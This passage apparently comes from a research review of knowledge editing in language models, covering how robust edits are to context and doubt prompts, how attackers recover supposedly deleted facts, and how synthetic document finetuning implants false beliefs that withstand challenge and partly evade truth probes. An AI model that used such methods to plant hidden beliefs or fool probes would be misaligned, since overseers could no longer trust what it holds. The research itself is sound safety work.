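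### Changing the prompt or the edit

Ma and colleagues tried three repairs for ROME on 1,000 CounterFact facts. The first added long passages and dialogues to ROME's random prefixes. In the second, either the edited model or GLM-4, a separate language model, reduced the user's text to a short statement of the knowledge it called for, and the edited model then answered with that statement added to the prompt. The third used the same two steps, but only for questions that referred to the subject by a pronoun. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages include the direct prompt, on which every version scored about 100%.

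| Repair | Cloze | Related context | Context and pronoun | Doubt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 55.6 | 21.0 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Varied prefixes | 70.6 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 13.5 | 57.0 |
| Extraction, edited model | 41.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| Extraction, GLM-4 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Pronoun resolution | 66.7 | 62.6 | 36.8 | 16.9 | 56.6 |

The extraction results show that many edits survive in the weights and that the model can recall them when given a suitable prompt. But the extraction instructions include three solved examples, and one is a doubt prompt from the test whose solution omits the user's objection. The model may simply have learned to discard that objection. Excluding doubt prompts, the average for the other four prompts rises only from 60.9% to 62.3% when the edited model does the extraction, though it still rises to 77.9% when GLM-4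 does it. These gains may be inflated too, because the other two examples are a cloze prompt and a dialogue.

Yan and colleagues tried to stabilise the key with a module called REP. It adds a small trained network after the key and a gate that switches the network on for tokens that need the edit. The network moves the keys for different versions of a subject's name towards $k_*$. For names that the module had not seen in training, ROME's success rose from 62.6% to 75.5%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 66.4 points, but that was for another method, EMMET, on names with shuffled tokens that the module had seen in training. On the benchmark's ordinary paraphrases, REP raised ROME's score only from 63.8% to 66.9%. Those paraphrases keep the subject's name and change the words around it, so unstable keys probably explain only a small part of why edits fail on them.

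CoRE deals with context while the edit is being made. MEMIT's usual prefixes begin with common words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE builds its prefixes from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, and adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

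Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the model's internal vector in layer $\ell$ after prefix $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, $D$ is the dimension of the vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the vectors are similar across prefixes. When the prompt followed words linked to the old answer, the new prefixes alone raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. CoRE did no more damage than MEMIT to unrelated facts.

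An edit that resists context is of little use if it ruins the model's general ability. EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, scored 90.5% after the same words, better than CoRE. But the edited model averaged only 7.4% on five tests of general ability, down from 49.9% before editing.

Other methods were designed mainly to limit such damage. AlphaEdit projects the weight change so that it has little effect on keys for existing knowledge. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, also restricted the key and the value. SUIT removes from the key whatever 10,000 sampled entities have in common, such as being a proper noun. It then changes the model's internal vector $h$ along just two learned directions:

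$$\delta' = (h^{T}w_2 - h^{T}w_1)(w_1 - w_2)$$

Moving along $w_1$ mainly promotes the new answer, and moving against $w_2$ mainly suppresses the old one. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, SUIT succeeded on 99.7% of direct prompts and AlphaEdit on 97.3%. SUIT preserved 74.2% of neighbouring facts and AlphaEdit 31.0%. SUIT also outperformed the other methods on CHED, a benchmark that two of SUIT's three authors had helped build.

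### Steering the model as it answers

Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal vectors while it generates an answer. SAKE, a method from 2025, learns a linear map from the vectors associated with the old fact to those associated with the new one, and applies it in the final layer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits to find a better place to intervene. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. The paper's method, MEGA, therefore steers a range of layers, from 13 to 31 in Llama-2-7B.

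Edits made with SAKE and MEGA almost completely withstand the doubt prompts of Ma and colleagues. When the prompt only challenged the edited answer, SAKE scored 0.92 and MEGA 1.00 on Llama-2-7B, against 0.03 for ROME. When the prompt also supplied the old answer and an apology, SAKE scored 0.96, MEGA 0.97 and ROME 0.41. ROME did worse under the milder challenge, the opposite of what seemed likely from the combined scores for the 13-billion-parameter model. On GPT-2 XL, ROME did better under the milder challenge, scoring 0.36 against 0.07 for the stronger one. The effect of a doubt prompt evidently depends on the model as well as on the edit.

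The steering results come from only 120 edits. They also depend on a scope detector, which switches the steering on when the prompt is similar enough to the edited fact. SERAC used a classifier for the same purpose, and the classifier failed on cloze prompts. The doubt prompts are easier for a detector because they repeat the direct prompt word for word. A detector would be more likely to fail on Ma and colleagues' cloze prompts or related passages, but Cao and colleagues report no results for either.

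MEGA also did poorly when a question required combining the new fact with another. Cao and colleagues tested this with another 120 edits, to facts about well-known subjects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should be able to name that sibling's profession. On Llama-2-7B, MEGA scored 0.07 on such questions and ROME scored 0.20. MEGA did better than ROME, scoring 0.25 to ROME's 0.04, when the question identified the subject indirectly, such as by calling Prince the founder of Paisley Park Records. MEGA left other facts about the subject, such as who Prince's mother was, intact in 33% of tests, compared with 53% for ROME.

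## What the results mean for editing as a safety tool

Ma and colleagues describe the risks of fragile edits in terms of information security. If an old answer returns, the model may disclose something its developers meant to hide, which threatens confidentiality. Hallucinations threaten the integrity and availability of information.

How robust an edit needs to be depends on its purpose. If the goal is to remove private or dangerous knowledge, no prompt should be able to recover it, and if the weights are public, neither should anyone who inspects them. Correcting false or harmful content requires only that the model give the new answer in ordinary conversation and otherwise behave as before. An edit meant to control what a model believes must make the model act on the new fact even when nobody mentions it, and keep to that fact when someone disputes it.

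### Removing private or dangerous knowledge

Ma and colleagues found that the old answer appeared more often where edits failed more often, and that long passages about the subject made it much more likely to return. They concluded that the original memories are "not erased but suppressed". If they are right, editing is a poor way to delete a secret from a model, because an ordinary conversation might reveal it.

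The inference holds only if the old answer came from the model's memory and not from clues in the passages or the doubt prompts. A good control would be a model that never learned the fact. If that model named the old answer as often as the edited model did, the reversions would not be evidence about whether the edit erased the fact. This objection is weaker for the secrets that people most want removed. An account of someone's career wouldn't help a model guess their phone number, so if the number came back after an edit, it would probably have come from memory.

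Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME and MEMIT to make GPT-J give an empty answer in place of a fact it knew, then tried to recover the fact. They counted an attempt as a success if the right answer was among at most 20 candidates, since a secret is hardly safe once an attacker has a short list. On CounterFact, their best attempts recovered 38% of the facts deleted with ROME and 73% of those deleted with MEMIT. On zsRE, the figures were 59% and 89%. They recovered some answers from traces inside the model and others by rewording the question. Twenty guesses will sometimes include the right language or country by luck, but even a single guess succeeded for 18% of the CounterFact facts deleted with ROME. One defence cut the success rate of one kind of recovery to about 2%, but none worked against every kind.

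The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as a weakness that editing shares with unlearning, the family of methods that train a model to forget. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* supports that view, since it found attention heads linked to a fact's return in models that had supposedly unlearned the fact, as it had in edited models.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for editing in *Editing as Unlearning*. They tried to remove facts by editing the model's answer to "I don't know", then measured the share of the correct answer's words that it still produced. On 40 real-world facts in Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit cut this share from about 0.82 to 0.08, or to 0.14 when the questions were reworded, while facts that should have stayed scored 0.69. Gradient difference, one of the better unlearning methods in the comparison, scored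 0.30 on the targeted facts (0.42 after rewording) and 0.62 on the others. AlphaEdit did much worse on facts the model had learned in recent fine-tuning, where the score for facts it should have kept fell from 1.0 to 0.25. These tests measure only outputs, so they can't rule out the internal traces that Patil and colleagues found.

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* comes closer to providing the control missing from Ma and colleagues' study. Its questions are about invented authors, so a model trained on only 90% of the material shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the other 10%. The study compared this model with models edited by ROME, IKE or WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory. It tested each method with three kinds of replacement answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or an evasion.

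Only two of the nine combinations came statistically close to real ignorance of the authors. One was ROME with "dummy", but its combined score on everything else was 0.15, against 0.61 for the model never trained on the authors. The other, IKE with wrong answers, scored 0.47, but IKE works through the prompt, so the weights still hold all the information about the authors. None of the four unlearning methods in the comparison came that close, which suggests that deletion is hard with any of these methods.

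A realistic request is often harder still, because a person who asks to be forgotten wants every fact about them removed. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that existing methods fall short because separate edits to prompts about the same entity are inconsistent with one another. Deletions may also not last. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erased knowledge partly returned after later edits to unrelated concepts. In one model, the loss on an erased concept fell from 8.91 to 4.85 after two such edits, which means the probability of the right answer rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, still far below the original 95%. The change is small, but it means that deletions may need to be checked again after every further edit.

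In the newest test, *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) studied five open-weight models and six editing and unlearning techniques. They found that old answers often remain recoverable and that making edits more robust disturbs neighbouring facts more. There is therefore better evidence now than Ma and colleagues could give that edits suppress facts rather than erase them, and an edit is not proof that a model no longer holds a fact.

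### Controlling what a model believes

A model that repeats a new fact may still ignore it when planning or calculating. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this difference "belief depth". They count a fact as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents true statements.

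They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model ten times the size of Ma and colleagues' smaller one. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022
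- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

Each fact came with a story of several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, editing and synthetic document finetuning as ways of implanting the facts. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For editing, they used AlphaEdit. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat the new fact as true. To produce these, a language model proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, and then wrote, criticised and revised the full texts. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

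Slocum and colleagues tested indirect use with tasks that relied on a false fact without asking for it. If the false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), they might ask the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. Prompted and document-trained models generally used the false facts, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

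Prompted models often gave up their false beliefs when challenged, and AlphaEdit again did poorly, but document-trained models mostly kept theirs. In one test, the instructions told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns of debate pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth, and some document-trained models tried to persuade the opposing model instead. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, document-trained models showed no consistent return to the truth even when they reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens.

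The blatant falsehoods were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell true statements from false ones. For most facts implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probes classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. A stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model searched for any single direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained ones about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove the model disbelieves it,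 because the probe may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents.

AlphaEdit's poor results partly reflect the task. AlphaEdit accepts only a subject, an old object and a new object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single claims and force them into that form. A claim about the margin by which a 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed, for example, has no short subject or object. When the claims had too little context, the model couldn't link them into one story. Adding context meant that the vector at the end of the subject also carried information about the surrounding words, so the edit attached the new value to a noisy key. Producing more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is unsuited to complicated beliefs, including many that matter for safety, but it provides little evidence about how deeply the method can implant a simple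 triple.

The success of document training also suggests why ordinary edits depend so much on wording. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their indirect use of the fact compared with training on paraphrases of the same story. ROME, by contrast, learns a fact from one sentence with a few random words in front.

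Document training can also lead models to mention the implanted fact when answering questions only distantly related to it, though the added web pages reduce this. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover the original fact, so their results don't show that the method deletes it. They studied isolated facts, whereas some safety uses would require changing a whole system of beliefs or a model's values.

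### Correcting errors without causing others

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many corrections don't carry over to a different kind of question, even though corrections usually replace a false answer with a true one that other facts should support. They applied 1,000 edits from zsRE to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave the model multiple-choice questions with its old answer and the correct new one as options. For example, the model had said that "Aubert" discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the correct answer was John Russell Hind. The table gives percentages for the new answer.

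| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses it | Chooses it after a passage supporting the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, two recent methods built for long series of edits, the model wrote the new answer far more often than it chose that answer on the multiple-choice test. The paper's text places both methods below the unedited model on that test, but its table places them slightly above. UltraEdit's lead is too small to mean much, because changing only the question template moved the unedited model's score to around 40%.

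AlphaEdit is the exception, and it did well here on the short, single facts its designers built it for. But its score fell sharply when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. The instructions told the model to use the information given as well as its own knowledge, so part of this drop comes from the model following them, as with Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts. Still, the unedited model, which had never learned the correction, chose the right answer more often than the edited one.

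Facts that change repeatedly are another problem. When Gu and colleagues replaced the corrections with false answers and then restored the corrections, AlphaEdit's multiple-choice score recovered only to 56.8%.

Corrections can also damage the rest of the model. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods preserved general ability for fewer than about 20 successive edits, and that safety weakened after a few dozen. After 10,000 edits, some models returned only empty or random text. The safety result is less clear because the tests used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a toxic text recognition task, neither of which measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Many scores also improved after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues suspected was a symptom of wider damage.

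Later work found harm that these benchmarks can miss. Many assistants answer from retrieved documents as well as from memory, and must decide which to trust. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, to tell good evidence from bad, measured that decision on facts that nobody had edited. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$ that contradicts the model's memory, the measure is

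$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Here $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the unedited model's answer from memory and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the passage's answer. A large positive value means the model favors the passage's answer, and a large negative value means it favors the answer from memory. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, the spread of these values shrank by 38% for passages making false claims. The edited model was worse at distinguishing between cases, and its confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether it was right.

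General damage to the model doesn't explain why MEMIT harmed its ranking of its own decisions. MEMIT lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 62.8% to 60.5%. Random changes to the weights did slightly less harm to the ranking, even though they cut the MMLU score to 37.3%. Light low-rank fine-tuning on the same edits had a similar effect to MEMIT with no loss on MMLU, so the problem isn't specific to locate-then-edit methods. It may also affect synthetic document finetuning, which uses the same kind of training.

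In a test with retrieved documents, accuracy on unedited facts fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT. Each question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, a harder mix than most searches would return. Still, correcting a thousand facts this way may make the model easier to mislead about others. Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and method, including AlphaEdit on Qwen, fell to chance on MMLU when run with recommended settings. Edit success stayed at 100%, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would have missed the damage.

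### Where an imperfect edit may be enough

These results are a stronger argument against long series of edits than against a single urgent correction. Editing is still cheap and fast. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* reports that MEMIT needed about 120 hours on one graphics card to make 10,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, or roughly 43 seconds each. For synthetic document finetuning, generating about 20 million tokens of text per fact cost $16 to $80, before any training. That is affordable for one important belief but expensive for thousands of routine updates. However, some editing methods need long preparation or tuning, and those that add modules to a model may not run on standard serving software.

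Edits made with newer methods such as CoRE and SUIT hold up better when related text precedes the question, so Ma and colleagues' scores for ROME and MEMIT understate how well editing can now work in a conversation. For a low-stakes correction, an edit that usually works may be better than leaving the error in place until the next model.

Some applications don't involve open conversation. A program that fills the same template with a product name and reads off one field mainly needs the edit to work for that template. Ma and colleagues suggest uses with strict limits or precise triggers, such as authorisation systems, where a narrow edit could even be an advantage. But an authorisation system has to withstand people trying to get round it, so it would need tests against deliberate attacks as well as a high success rate on the expected prompt.
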